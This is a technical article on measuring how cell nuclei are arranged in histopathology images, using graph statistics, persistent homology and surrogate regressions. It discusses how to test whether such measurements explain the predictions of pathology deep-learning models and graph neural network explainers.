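A cell graph joins neighbouring nuclei with lines, called edges. A k-nearest-neighbour graph joins each nucleus to the $k$ closest others. A Delaunay graph joins three nuclei into a triangle whenever the circle through them contains no other nucleus. In both, spreading all the nuclei twice as far apart doubles the edge lengths but leaves the connections unchanged. Some networks take these graphs as input, but here they only supply statistics.

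The simplest statistic is average edge length. If each nucleus is linked only to its nearest neighbour ($k=1$) and the nuclei are placed at random, the expected average is $1/(2\sqrt{\lambda})$, or 25 µm in the 100-nucleus field. The Clark–Evans index divides the observed average by this expected value, so an observed average of 15 µm gives an index of 0.6, which indicates clustering.

The clustering coefficient measures how often a nucleus's neighbours are also joined to each other:

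$$C_i=\frac{2e_i}{k_i(k_i-1)}$$

Here $k_i$ is the number of neighbours of nucleus $i$, and $e_i$ is the number of edges among them. A nucleus with four neighbours has six possible pairs, so three edges give a coefficient of 0.5.

The share of edges that join two different cell types measures mixing. With 80 tumour cells and 20 lymphocytes, shuffling the labels would leave about 32% of edges joining different types. A much lower share means the two types occupy separate areas.

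Some graph statistics carry almost no information about how nuclei are arranged. In a large Delaunay graph, nuclei have an average of just under six neighbours regardless of their arrangement, although the spread of neighbour counts does vary.

### Persistent homology

Persistent homology measures how nuclei form connected groups and loops. In a Rips filtration, the software gradually increases a distance $t$, joins any two nuclei that are at most $t$ apart, and fills in any triangle whose three sides are present. It records the values of $t$ at which each group or loop appears and disappears.

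Four nuclei at the corners of a 20 µm square show how this works:

| Distance $t$ (µm) | What happens | Separate groups | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The four nuclei are unconnected | 4 | 0 |
| 20 | The four sides of the square appear | 1 | 1 |
| 28.3 | The diagonals appear and triangles fill the square | 1 | 0 |

At 20 µm, the four groups merge into one and a loop appears. The loop lasts until the distance reaches the length of the diagonals, 20√2 ≈ 28.3 µm, so its lifetime is about 8.3 µm. Researchers plot these pairs of start and end values for a whole image in a persistence diagram, then summarise it with numbers such as the average lifetime.

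Abousamra, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Topology-Guided Multi-Class Cell Context Generation for Digital Pathology*, grow a disc around each nucleus and record the disc's radius. For the same square, the loop would appear at 10 µm and disappear at 14.1 µm, half the Rips values. Anyone comparing published lifetimes needs to check which convention the software follows.

Glands are an obvious application because their rings of nuclei form loops that persist over a wide range of distances. For 12 evenly spaced nuclei on a circle with a radius of 40 µm, the loop appears at a distance of 20.7 µm, when neighbouring nuclei connect, and disappears at 69.3 µm.

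### How segmentation errors carry over

If software misses 16% of nuclei at random, the measured density falls by 16%, but K stays the same on average because the number of neighbours falls in the same proportion. For randomly placed nuclei, nearest-neighbour distances grow by about 9%. But software tends to make more mistakes where nuclei touch. When it merges neighbours into one object, it removes the close pairs that K counts at short distances, so a crowded area can look less clustered than it is.

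Splitting nuclei has the opposite effect. Suppose the software splits five of 100 randomly placed nuclei into halves whose centres are 5 µm apart. The average number of neighbours within 5 µm rises from 0.03 to about 0.13, which looks like strong clustering. Within 20 µm, the same error raises the average by only about a fifth.

Errors in cell type matter most when one type is rare. If a region has 900 tumour cells and 100 lymphocytes, and the software labels 10% of the tumour cells as lymphocytes, it reports 190 lymphocytes, of which 90 are false. The false ones lie among tumour cells, so the cross-type K makes it look as if lymphocytes have invaded the tumour.

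A single mistake can change a loop considerably. These are the values for the 12-nucleus gland:

| What the software detects | Loop appears (µm) | Loop disappears (µm) | Lifetime (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 nuclei | 20.7 | 69.3 | 48.6 |
| Only 11 of the 12 | 40.0 | 69.3 | 29.3 |
| All 12, plus debris at the centre | 20.7 | 40.0 | 19.3 |

If cell detection varies with the stain, all these summaries can reflect differences in staining. A hospital with paler slides might appear to have lower cell density and more broken glands. One check is to have a pathologist correct the detected cells in a few fields from each hospital, then recompute the summaries.

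### What the summaries leave out

Every summary computed from centroids leaves out the colour, size and texture of nuclei, as well as much of their arrangement. *A Cautionary Example on the Use of Second-Order Methods for Analyzing Point Patterns* (Baddeley and Silverman, 1984) constructs a pattern that is clearly not random but has the same K function as a random one.

Their construction divides the plane into equal squares. Each square independently contains no points with probability 1/10, one point with probability 8/9, or ten points with probability 1/90, and the points lie at random within the square. With squares 50 µm wide, the 500 µm field has 100 squares and an average of 100 nuclei. These are the average numbers of squares of each kind:

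| Nuclei in the square | Random pattern | Baddeley–Silverman pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 36.8 | 88.9 |
| 2 to 9 | 26.4 | 0 |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 1.1 |

K depends only on the average number of pairs at each distance. A square with ten nuclei contains 90 ordered pairs (each pair is counted once from each nucleus), but only one square in 90 has ten nuclei, so the average is one pair per square. A random pattern with one nucleus per square on average has the same average number of pairs. Counts in different squares are independent and have the same averages in both patterns, so the average number of pairs spanning two squares also matches. K is therefore $\pi r^2$ at every distance, and the pair correlation function, which is derived from K, is always 1.

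A tight group of ten lymphocytes can matter biologically, but it would not show up in either function when averaged over many such fields. Counting the nuclei in each square would reveal it. So even if K doesn't explain a model's predictions, those predictions may still depend on how the cells are arranged.

Abousamra and colleagues point out that a persistence diagram does not record cell types, so a ring of tumour cells and an identical ring of stromal cells give the same result. They therefore added information about the cell types and density around each hole. A persistence diagram also omits where the loops are, so moving a cluster of small loops from one end of an image to the other can leave the diagram unchanged.

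Pothagoni and Schweinhart (2025), in *Classification of Histopathology Slides with Persistent Homology Convolutions*, tested whether location within the image matters. They divided each image into 256 small windows, computed a persistence summary for each, and gave the summaries to a small convolutional network, arranged as the windows were in the image. The network classified bone cancer images as living tumour, dead tumour or no tumour.

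| Input to the network | Best accuracy | Average over 1,000 training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale image | 90.8% | 80.5% |
| One persistence summary of the whole image | 74.2% | 63.0% |
| Persistence summaries of small windows | 91.7% | 84.8% |
| Image and window summaries | 93.9% | 86.5% |

The window summaries clearly beat the whole-image summary, so location seems to matter here. The advantage over the image is less certain. The difference between 90.8% and 91.7% is about two of the roughly 229 test images, and Pothagoni and Schweinhart chose the training settings that gave the highest test accuracy. They computed the summaries from pixel brightness, not cell centroids, so the loops partly reflect the size, shape and darkness of nuclei. The result supports keeping local detail, but doesn't show that cell positions alone are enough to classify the images.

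### Which summaries predicted survival in lung cancer

Park, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Analysis for AI-segmented Histopathology Images*, collected 27 kinds of spatial summary in a free online tool and tried them on 1,578 tissue regions from 188 lung cancer patients, with about 12,000 cells per region. For functions such as K, they reduced each curve to two numbers that capture most of the variation between regions. They tested each summary separately for an association with survival, adjusting for age and cancer stage.

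| Summary | p-value |
|---|---|
| Longest lifetime of a group, tumour and stromal cells | 0.005 |
| Spread of the distances at which groups merge, tumour and stromal cells | 0.018 |
| Pair correlation, tumour and immune cells | 0.028 |
| Cross-type L, tumour and immune cells | 0.065 |
| Best cross-type K (tumour and stromal cells) | 0.143 |

The p-values for the pair correlation function and two topological summaries were below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the p-value for K was not. Park and colleagues attribute this difference to K being cumulative, which can hide what happens at a particular distance.

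L is the square root of K/π, so the two contain the same information, but for tumour and immune cells L had a p-value of 0.065 while K's was above 0.20. The difference must come from how the analysis compressed and modelled the curves. K grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the two numbers that describe most of its variation probably reflect mainly long distances. The result is therefore weak evidence that K lacks information about survival.

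Chance could also explain much of the table. Park and colleagues found 3 summaries with p-values below 0.05, 7 below 0.10, 11 below 0.15 and 16 below 0.20. The counts would also rise roughly in proportion to the threshold if none of the summaries were related to survival. Park and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, and they describe the study as exploratory, not as a comparison of methods.

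In their second dataset, precancerous tissue from the mouths of 128 patients, none of the three leading summaries from the lung data had a p-value below 0.05. The pair correlation between tumour and immune cells had a p-value of 0.142, and the strongest association was with the number of loops formed by tumour and stromal cells. The regions were much smaller, with about 1,000 cells each, and Park and colleagues caution that region size can affect which summaries appear to matter.

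## Testing whether cell-arrangement measurements account for the model

Park and colleagues related cell arrangement to survival directly, but did not test what a neural network does with it. Suppose a researcher trains a network to predict survival from the same slides, and the spatial summaries predict survival just as accurately. Equal accuracy would be weak evidence that the network measures how cells are arranged.

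### Three tests of a summary

Researchers who claim that certain measurements account for a model may be relying on any of three tests:

- In a label test, they check whether the measurements predict the label as accurately as the model does.
- In an output test, they check whether the measurements predict the model's own output for new patients.
- In a rearrangement test, they move the cells while keeping their number, types and appearance the same, and check whether the model's output changes.

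A model and a classifier based on the measurements can be equally accurate and still disagree often. Suppose there are two possible answers and each gets 85 of 100 tumours right. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which can happen for up to 30 tumours.

| How the errors fall | Both wrong | Only one wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same tumours | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| Independently | about 2 | about 26 | about 75% |
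| On different tumours | 0 | 30 | 70% |

So two classifiers with 85% accuracy may agree on 70% to 100% of cases. In the middle row, they agree on three-quarters of the tumours only because both tend to predict the true grade. Among high-grade tumours alone, knowing one classifier's answer wouldn't help predict the other's. An output test should therefore also report agreement separately for each true grade.

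In a label test, finding that the classifier trained on the measurements does clearly worse than the model is more informative than finding that they do equally well. If the model computed its score from the measurements alone, a well-fitted classifier using the same measurements could match it. If the best such classifier does much worse, the model probably uses something else as well.

Passing an output test doesn't prove that the model uses a feature either. In the four-tumour example, nuclear width perfectly predicts the output of model A, which uses only glands. Only the rearrangement test changes the cell arrangement itself.

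### Predicting the model's own scores

For an output test, the researcher fits a simple model, called a surrogate, that imitates the original using only the measurements. Its accuracy in predicting the original's output on new cases is called its fidelity. To find out what arrangement contributes, the researcher adds the measurements in blocks:

1. Run the frozen model on patients outside its training data and record its score before the logistic function turns it into a probability. On its training patients, the model may have memorised the labels.
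2. Measure the cells in the same tissue. The first block contains the density of each cell type, the second contains nuclear morphology, and the third contains arrangement, such as the pair correlation function and clustering coefficients.
3. Divide these patients into five groups. Holding out one group at a time, fit a regression on counts, another on counts and morphology, and a third on all three blocks.
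4. Predict the scores of the held-out patients and compute R² for each regression.
5. Report how much each block adds, and how much variation remains unexplained.

The full regression for patient $i$ is

$$s_i=\beta_0+\boldsymbol{\beta}_c^{\top}\mathbf{c}_i+\boldsymbol{\beta}_m^{\top}\mathbf{m}_i+\boldsymbol{\beta}_a^{\top}\mathbf{a}_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where $s_i$ is the model's score, $\mathbf{c}_i$, $\mathbf{m}_i$ and $\mathbf{a}_i$ are the counts, morphology and arrangement, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. The contribution of arrangement is

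$$\Delta R^2=R^2_{c,m,a}-R^2_{c,m}$$

Here are invented results:

| Measurements in the regression | Held-out R² | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | 0.48 | |
| Counts and morphology | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Counts, morphology and arrangement | 0.64 | 0.03 |

Suppose that arrangement alone predicts the model's scores with an R² of 0.45, but adding it to a regression that already includes counts and morphology raises R² by only 0.03. Counts and morphology then predict most of the variation that arrangement explains. A researcher who fitted only the first regression would miss this overlap and could report that arrangement explains almost half of the variation in the scores. The small increase doesn't mean that the model ignores arrangement, because the regressions don't show which of several correlated features the model uses.

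The counts block needs nonlinear density terms. When nuclei are placed at random, their average nearest-neighbour distance depends only on the density $\lambda$, but not linearly. If the counts block contains only $\lambda$, adding this distance can improve the fit and look like a contribution from arrangement. Including the square root and logarithm of each density in the block reduces the problem. Empty glass can cause a similar error because it lowers a patch's measured density but hardly changes the distances between nuclei, so the distances may measure crowding better than the density does.

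Technical signals also belong in the regression, before the counts. In a breast cancer study, Ndubuisi correlated the main axes of variation in patients' embeddings with thousands of cell and tissue measurements, and 14,616 of 49,973 correlations were significant. But scanner resolution correlated at about 0.58 with the two leading axes, and fewer than half of the significant results remained significant after adjustment for it. The share that did was 49% for measurements of which cells lie near lymphocytes and 67% for the percentages of each cell type, so cell neighbourhoods would have looked much more important without the adjustment.

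The unexplained 0.36 in the example also has several possible causes. The model may use a feature that nobody measured, or the segmentation software may have measured the right features badly. The model may also respond to the measured features in a way that a linear regression can't represent. Boosted trees can fit curves and combinations of features, so they help test this last possibility. If they raised R² from 0.64 to 0.80 on the same held-out patients, the regression's linear form would account for 0.16 of the 0.36.

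### Predicting gene activity from nuclear positions

Most published comparisons are label tests. Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, ran one that isolates nuclear positions. They used HEST-1k, a public collection that pairs H&E patches with measurements of gene activity in the same tissue. For each cancer type, the task was to predict the activity of 50 genes that vary strongly between patches.

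Svatko and colleagues took nuclei outlined by the segmentation tool CellViT and kept only their centroids. They joined each nucleus to its five nearest neighbours and drew the connecting lines as a black-and-white image, which leaves out colour, texture and nuclear size. They gave these images to ordinary image encoders and the centroids to small graph networks. They then used ridge regression to predict gene activity from the resulting embeddings, training and testing on different patients.

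The original patches are only 112 µm wide and often contain few cells. Svatko and colleagues therefore also merged up to nine neighbouring patches into larger regions and averaged their gene activity. These are the correlations between predicted and measured activity in the merged regions, averaged over genes, for the best model of each kind:

| Cancer | Cell count only | Positions only | Untrained network, full image | Natural-image model, full image | Pathology model, full image |
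|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Prostate | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Kidney | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Melanoma | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

In colon cancer, cell positions performed as well as the best natural-image model, which used the whole H&E image, and in prostate cancer they performed nearly as well. Pathology models performed best in every case, so cell positions don't contain all the information these models provide.

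The cell-count column uses only the number of cells in each region, expanded into 16 curved functions such as logarithms. Yet the positions column scores only 0.01 higher in colon and prostate cancer and 0.05 higher in the other two. The size of the gain also depends on the method. In melanoma, cell count scored 0.40 with boosted trees but 0.32 with ridge regression, so arrangement appears to add either 0.05 or 0.13.

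Svatko and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't yet prove that arrangement, rather than cell count, drives the predictions on real tissue. They showed that encoders can detect arrangement in principle. They generated 24 kinds of artificial point pattern, mostly with 800 to 1,000 points each, and a network trained to tell them apart reached an average F1 score of 0.87. For real tissue, they suggest comparing regions with equal cell counts or changing the arrangement in a controlled experiment.

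The colon, prostate and melanoma data also come from only two patients each, so each regression was fitted to one patient and predicted gene activity in the other. In the kidney data, which come from 24 patients, positions reached less than half the correlation of the best pathology model. In rectal cancer, which looks much like colon cancer under the microscope, cell count had a correlation of about zero and UNI2 had 0.31. Across all nine datasets in the benchmark, cell count averaged 0.28 and UNI2, the best pathology model, averaged 0.47.

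The results for individual genes are evidence against the pathology models simply relying on cell positions. H-Optimus-1 reached correlations above 0.8 for several genes, but its correlations were near or below zero for some genes that cell positions predicted well. If its predictions relied on the same arrangement of cells, it should have predicted those genes well too. However, the regression may have failed to find the relevant part of the embeddings because there were so few training patients.

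Cell-arrangement measurements can also tie with a pathology model because the model was tested in a weak set-up. Svatko and colleagues classified breast tissue images from the BRACS dataset into seven classes. With patches 224 µm wide, the best model using drawn cell graphs had a macro-F1 of 49%, slightly above the pathology model H-Optimus-1 at 48%. With patches 448 µm wide, H-Optimus-1 reached 76% and the best graph model only 53%. The two sets of images differ somewhat, because the researchers left out images too small to fill a larger patch. Still, someone who tried only the smaller patches might have concluded that cell arrangement performs as well as the pathology model.

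Averages of nuclear size and shape, which ignore where the nuclei are, scored 57% and 58% in these two experiments, beating the drawn graphs both times. Nuclear morphology therefore needs its own block of predictors in the regression, although Svatko and colleagues note that it may also carry some information about local density.

### Cell counts and tissue composition in breast cancer

The near-tie between embeddings and tissue composition (the proportions of cancer, stroma and other tissue) that Ndubuisi found for the basal genes comes from a wider comparison, which also included 54 cell-count features. These are the rank correlations between predicted and measured gene activity across 284 patients, each held out in turn:

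| Gene group | Tissue composition | 54 cell-count features | UNI2 embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormone-related (luminal) | 0.207 | 0.438 | 0.487 |
| Cell multiplication | 0.229 | 0.427 | 0.513 |
| Basal | 0.469 | 0.443 | 0.493 |
| Immune | 0.082 | 0.518 | 0.561 |

The cell-count features scored 0.043 to 0.085 below the embeddings for every group. The counts describe whole slides, whereas the embeddings came from about 200 patches per patient, which may have given the counts an advantage. The comparison also depends on the encoder. When an earlier version of the analysis used CONCH for the immune genes, the cell counts scored higher than the embeddings, 0.518 to 0.470.

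For the basal genes, Ndubuisi concludes that tissue composition fully explains the signal in the embeddings. The difference between 0.469 and 0.493 was not significant (p = 0.77), but that isn't evidence that the two are equal. Similar correlations also leave open whether the two sets of predictions resemble each other. If two predictions have correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the truth, their correlation with each other can lie anywhere in the range

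$$r_1r_2\pm\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

For 0.469 and 0.493, the correlation between the two methods' scores could be anywhere from −0.54 to almost 1, so patients with a high score from one method could tend to have a low score from the other.

Adding the composition measurements to the embeddings gave a correlation of only 0.497. If the predictions from the two sets were uncorrelated, the best combination of them would have reached about 0.68, so the two sets probably overlap heavily. Ridge regression may instead have made little use of the composition measurements, because there were only seven of them alongside 1,536 embedding values.

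These results support a role for the number and proportions of cells, not for their arrangement. They also concern gene activity, so they don't show how closely the simpler measurements would track the predictions made from the embeddings.

### Measurements that fall short of the model

In *Computational Mapping of Reactive Stroma in Prostate Cancer Yields Interpretable, Prognostic Biomarkers*, Pleasure, Redekop and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap. They trained a network, PROTAS, to recognise reactive stroma, which is connective tissue that changes in response to a nearby cancer. No public dataset marks this tissue, so they labelled stroma next to a prostate cancer as positive and stroma far from any cancer as negative. On 64 held-out test cases, PROTAS had an AUROC of 0.85.

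They then measured the nuclei and collagen fibres in the patches and trained several kinds of classifier on these measurements. The best had an AUROC of 0.728, about two-thirds as far above chance (0.5) as PROTAS's. Many of the measurements differed between the two kinds of stroma. Near the cancer, nuclei were larger and pointed in more varied directions, and there was more collagen, in shorter and less aligned fibres.

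Pleasure and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the network captures patterns beyond the predefined measurements. This is the most likely explanation, though measurement error may contribute, since a generative model produced the collagen maps. The gap doesn't show what the additional patterns are. They could be subtle changes in the stroma, or they could be normal differences between parts of the prostate, since stroma far from a cancer may come from a different part.

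PROTAS relied partly on features that depended on the kind of specimen. Its AUROC was 0.80 on an independent cohort but 0.49 on needle biopsies, no better than guessing. The biopsies also needed a different labelling rule, so the change of specimen may not explain the whole drop. Regressing PROTAS's scores on the nuclear and collagen measurements would show how much of its behaviour they explain, and whether the rest varies with anatomy or staining.

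### Adding measurements to the embeddings

Some studies add the measurements to the embeddings and check whether accuracy improves. This is useful for building a better classifier, but an improvement suggests that the measurements contain information the original classifier did not get from the embeddings. That counts against the claim that the classifier was already using them.

Shahid and AlGhamdi (2026), in *Interpretable Tissue Architecture Complements Pathology Foundation Models*, tried this on biopsies from 1,058 breast cancer patients, predicting whether the tumour has oestrogen and progesterone receptors, which guide hormone treatment. They outlined nuclei with HoVer-Net, joined any two less than 40 pixels apart, and computed 139 descriptors for each patch. They added the descriptors to embeddings from CTransPath or PLIP and trained four kinds of MIL model.

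Of the 139 descriptors that Shahid and AlGhamdi call tissue architecture, 80 measure nuclear morphology and 5 measure the proportions of cell types. The other 54 come from the cell graph, but they include the number of nuclei and the number of edges between each pair of cell types. Both counts rise as cells become more crowded, so a gain from these descriptors couldn't be attributed to arrangement alone.

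Adding the descriptors raised AUROC in all 16 comparisons, by 0.1 to 3.3 percentage points. However, Shahid and AlGhamdi had divided the descriptors into nine groups and tried all $2^9-1=511$ combinations of groups in each comparison. They chose the combination with the highest AUROC on the held-out patients and reported that same AUROC as the result.

The best of 511 combinations can show a gain by chance. Suppose that no combination helps and that each measured gain varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If these variations were independent, the best combination would appear to gain about 1.8 points, which is larger than 10 of the 16 gains in the study. The real combinations share descriptors and patients, so their results are correlated and the inflation should be smaller. Shahid and AlGhamdi acknowledge the problem and call the results exploratory. They ran no paired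 statistical tests. It would be safer to choose the combination using only the training patients and then test only that one on the held-out patients.

The result for all 139 descriptors together avoids this problem because it involves no choice among them. Without embeddings, the descriptors had an AUROC of 0.823 for oestrogen receptors and 0.777 for progesterone receptors. CTransPath embeddings reached 0.904 and 0.815 with the same kind of attention model. The descriptors therefore predict receptor status fairly well, but less well than the embeddings.

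On a lung dataset with only 45 patients, the order reversed. The AUROC for telling adenocarcinoma from normal tissue was 0.98 for descriptors alone, 0.86 for CTransPath, and 0.92 for the best combination of the two. Adding information shouldn't lower the achievable accuracy, so the classifier probably learned poorly from long inputs with so few patients. CTransPath's low score may have the same cause, in which case the score is weak evidence of what its embeddings lack.

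### Why attention pooling can't use the positions of patches

For some models, the result of the rearrangement test at large scales is known in advance. With the attention formula of Ilse and colleagues, shuffling the patches doesn't change the slide embedding, because it only changes the order in which the model adds the same weighted embeddings. The same is true of plain averaging.

An attention model has to give the same prediction for two slides with identical patches, even if the patches full of lymphocytes surround the tumour on one slide and lie in a far corner on the other. On real slides, however, the average distance from lymphocytes to the tumour, measured across the slide, might predict the model's output well. Tumours that lymphocytes surround may also contain more lymphocytes, and the model can respond to their number. The distance would then pass an output test even though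 the model cannot use it.

Transformers and graph networks can pass information between patches, but experiments are needed to show whether they use the patches' positions. Li and Su (2026), in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, tested this by shuffling the patch coordinates while keeping every embedding fixed. They call a model spatially blind if shuffling hardly affects it on a task where the arrangement of tissue matters. On breast cancer slides from TCGA, several models, including TransMIL, a transformer designed to use context, had almost the same AUC after complete shuffling. In a controlled benchmark, strong MIL models solved a task that depended only on which patches were present, but failed when the label depended only on a spatial pattern.

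Li and Su trace this to training. Composition, meaning how common each kind of patch is, is easy to learn because many patches contribute to it. Suppose a model adds a spatial score to a composition score. For a slide with label $Y$ and predicted probability $\hat{p}$, the training signal that reaches the spatial part is proportional to $\hat{p}-Y$. For a positive slide ($Y=1$), this difference is −0.5 at the start, when the model predicts 50%. Once composition has raised the prediction to 95%, the difference is −0.05, which leaves the spatial part little to learn from.

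The paper's own model, ResTopoMIL, learns composition first and freezes that part. It then trains a small graph network to correct the remaining errors, with a penalty if the network's internal representation of the slide stays too similar when the coordinates are shuffled. The trained model is more sensitive to shuffling, as intended. But training directly rewards this sensitivity, so it alone doesn't show that the model has learned a medically relevant pattern.

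An unchanged AUC is also weaker evidence than unchanged predictions, because shuffling could raise some slides' scores and lower others without changing the AUC. Reporting how much each slide's score changes on average would show whether this happens. Li and Su also point out that some tasks don't depend on large-scale arrangement, so ignoring it isn't a flaw in a model used for those tasks.

### Which scales of arrangement remain inside a patch

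Shuffling patches leaves the arrangement of cells inside each patch intact. In breast cancer, lobular tumours often grow as single-file strands of cells, while ductal tumours tend to form solid groups or glands. Li and Su used patches of 256 pixels at 20×, about 128 µm wide, which is enough to show part of a strand. A model could therefore recognise lobular cancer from the arrangement of cells within patches and still give the same prediction after complete shuffling. This means that what Li and Su call composition can include a great deal of fine-scale arrangement.

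How much survives depends on the width of the patch, $w$. Suppose a grid of non-overlapping patches covers the tissue. For two cells at distance $r$, in a random place and direction, the chance that both fall in the same patch is

$$P(r)=1-\frac{4r}{\pi w}+\frac{r^2}{\pi w^2}\qquad (r\le w)$$

For patches of 256 pixels, this gives:

| Distance between the cells | 40× (64 µm wide) | 20× (128 µm wide) | 5× (512 µm wide) |
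|---|---|---|---|
| 20 µm | 63% | 81% | 95% |
| 50 µm | 20% | 55% | 88% |
| 100 µm | 0% | 20% | 76% |

At 20×, most pairs of closely neighbouring cells fall within a single patch, but only a fifth of pairs 100 µm apart do. An attention model using these patches could therefore respond to clustering at 20 µm if the encoder preserves that information, but it couldn't directly detect whether lymphocytes lie 500 µm from the tumour's edge.

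Whole structures are harder to fit in a patch than pairs. The 12-nucleus gland from the discussion of persistent homology is 80 µm across, so it can't fit in a 64 µm patch. If the gland is placed at random, it has a 14% chance of lying entirely within one patch when patches are 128 µm wide, and a 71% chance when they are 512 µm wide. But the 512 µm patches have only 5× magnification, which is too low to show nuclei in detail. Reading the slide at two magnifications is one way around this trade-off, and overlapping the patches would also keep more glands whole.

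Some whole-slide summaries need only the cell counts within each patch. If each grid square used to calculate the Morisita–Horn index is one patch, the index depends on how many tumour cells and lymphocytes each patch contains, so shuffling the patches doesn't change it. An attention model could respond to this kind of mixing. Cross-type K at 500 µm, by contrast, depends on pairs of cells in different patches, so the model's output can track it only if it correlates with some feature within patches.

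A claim that a model uses cell arrangement should state the distance involved and the patch width. Shuffling patch coordinates tests only the arrangement between patches. Testing the arrangement within patches requires changing the image itself, for example by moving immune cells while keeping their number the same.

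## Explaining models whose input is a graph of cells

Immune cells are difficult to move within an image, but some models take only a list of cells as input, and changing the coordinates in that list is easy. A graph neural network for tissue receives the nuclei found by segmentation software, features of each nucleus, and the links between neighbouring nuclei. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) notes that the trained network, the links and the features fully determine the prediction. If the only features are nuclear area and circularity, a faithful explanation can involve only those features and the links.

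The laboratory's measurements limit which cell types an explanation can include. Software can't reliably identify regulatory T cells on H&E slides, but it can in multiplexed tissue, where the laboratory marks several proteins in the same section. *A Graph Based Neural Network Approach to Immune Profiling of Multiplexed Tissue* (2022) used cell types identified this way to predict tumour stage, and in one example the area most important to the prediction was a large cluster of regulatory T cells.

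A fixed list of features doesn't rule out technical signals, because staining can affect measurements such as nuclear area.

### One round of message passing

In each round of message passing, the network combines the features of a nucleus with those of its neighbours. Jaume, Pati and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, use this update:

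$$\mathbf{h}_v^{\text{new}}=\mathrm{MLP}\Big(\mathbf{h}_v+\frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(v)|}\sum_{u\in\mathcal{N}(v)}\mathbf{h}_u\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_v$ contains the features of nucleus $v$, $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of nuclei linked to it, and MLP is a small neural network with learned weights. Suppose three nuclei form a chain, A–B–C, and the only feature is area in µm². Leaving out the MLP gives these values:

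| Nucleus | Area | Linked to | Average area of neighbours | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | B | 60 | 100 |
| B | 60 | A and C | 70 | 130 |
| C | 100 | B | 60 | 160 |

The network then averages the nuclei's new values to describe the whole graph, which gives 130. If C were linked to A instead of B, the new values would be 120, 100 and 140, with an average of 120. The output therefore depends on which nuclei are linked, even when the nuclei themselves are the same. It doesn't depend on the distance between linked nuclei, because this input doesn't include distances.

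After a second round of message passing, the value for a nucleus also depends on nuclei two links away. Jaume and colleagues use three rounds and remove links longer than 12.5 µm, so message passing can carry information at most 37.5 µm. Their network could still respond to larger patterns, because the features of each nucleus include its position in the image.

### How explainers choose important nuclei

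The breast tissue images in that study contain an average of 1,468 nuclei each. The network can use only these nuclei and the links between them. To estimate which of them mattered, researchers use explainers, methods that score the nuclei or links by importance.

GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the graph that is enough to produce the same prediction. A graph has far too many possible parts to test each one, so Ying and colleagues give every link a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights by gradient descent. A second set of weights selects features. Jaume, Pati and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Explainable Graph Representations in Digital Pathology*, adapted the method to weight nuclei instead of links, since pathologists reason about cells. Their version, CGExplainer, minimises

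$$L=L_{\text{KD}}+0.005\sum_i m_i+0.1\,H(m)$$

where $m_i$ is the weight of nucleus $i$. The first term penalises any change from the original prediction, and the second penalises keeping many nuclei. The third, an entropy, is largest when the weights are 0.5 and pushes them towards 0 or 1. This matters because a weight of 0.5 halves every feature of a nucleus, which may not describe any real nucleus.

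CGExplainer discarded 95% of the nuclei when the network classified breast tissue into two classes, and 77% when it used five. The search stops if the predicted class changes, so the remaining nuclei are always sufficient to give the original class, but a different set might be sufficient too.

The other common explainers adapt heatmap methods used for images. Graph Grad-CAM uses the Grad-CAM formula with nuclei in place of image positions. Graph Grad-CAM++ also weights the nuclei individually when it averages the gradients.

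GraphLRP passes relevance backwards along the links. In the three-nucleus example, the new value for B is 130, the sum of 60 from B itself, 20 from A and 50 from C. GraphLRP would therefore assign 46% of that value's relevance to B, 15% to A and 38% to C.

### Comparing the chosen nuclei between classes

Jaume and colleagues made the first quantitative comparison of these explainers in terms that pathologists use. They trained a graph network on BRACS, a collection of 4,391 breast tissue images from 325 slides, to distinguish benign, atypical and malignant tissue. Its weighted F1 score was 74%. They then compared GNNExplainer (with weights on nuclei), the two Grad-CAM methods, GraphLRP and a random choice of nuclei:

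1. Select the $k$ most important nuclei in each image.
2. Measure five concepts: nuclear size, shape, shape variation, spacing and chromatin texture.
3. Draw a histogram of each measurement for each class.
4. Compute the Wasserstein distance between two classes' histograms, which is the average distance that values must move to turn one histogram into the other.
5. Repeat this for $k$ = 5, 10, and so on up to 50, and combine the results into a separability score for each concept.

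For example, if the chosen nuclei have areas of 30, 40 and 50 µm² in benign tissue and 60, 70 and 90 µm² in malignant tissue, the Wasserstein distance is (30 + 30 + 40) / 3 ≈ 33 µm². The study normalises the measurements first so that different concepts are comparable.

Three pathologists also ranked the concepts by their relevance to each pair of classes. Jaume and colleagues correlated these rankings with the separability scores. The results for benign and malignant tissue were:

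| Explainer | Highest separability of any concept | Average separability | Correlation with pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 6.24 | 2.78 | 0.36 |
| Graph Grad-CAM++ | 4.42 | 2.58 | 0.58 |
| Graph Grad-CAM | 4.41 | 2.57 | 0.57 |
| GraphLRP | 2.46 | 1.59 | −0.49 |
| Random choice | 1.26 | 1.00 | −0.31 |

GNNExplainer separated the classes best, mainly by nuclear size. Spacing separated them least, with a score of 0.80. The correlations with the pathologists are much less certain because each uses only five concepts. Two unrelated sets of five scores would have a correlation of 0.58 or stronger, positive or negative, roughly 30% of the time. For benign and atypical tissue, no explainer correlated positively with the pathologists.

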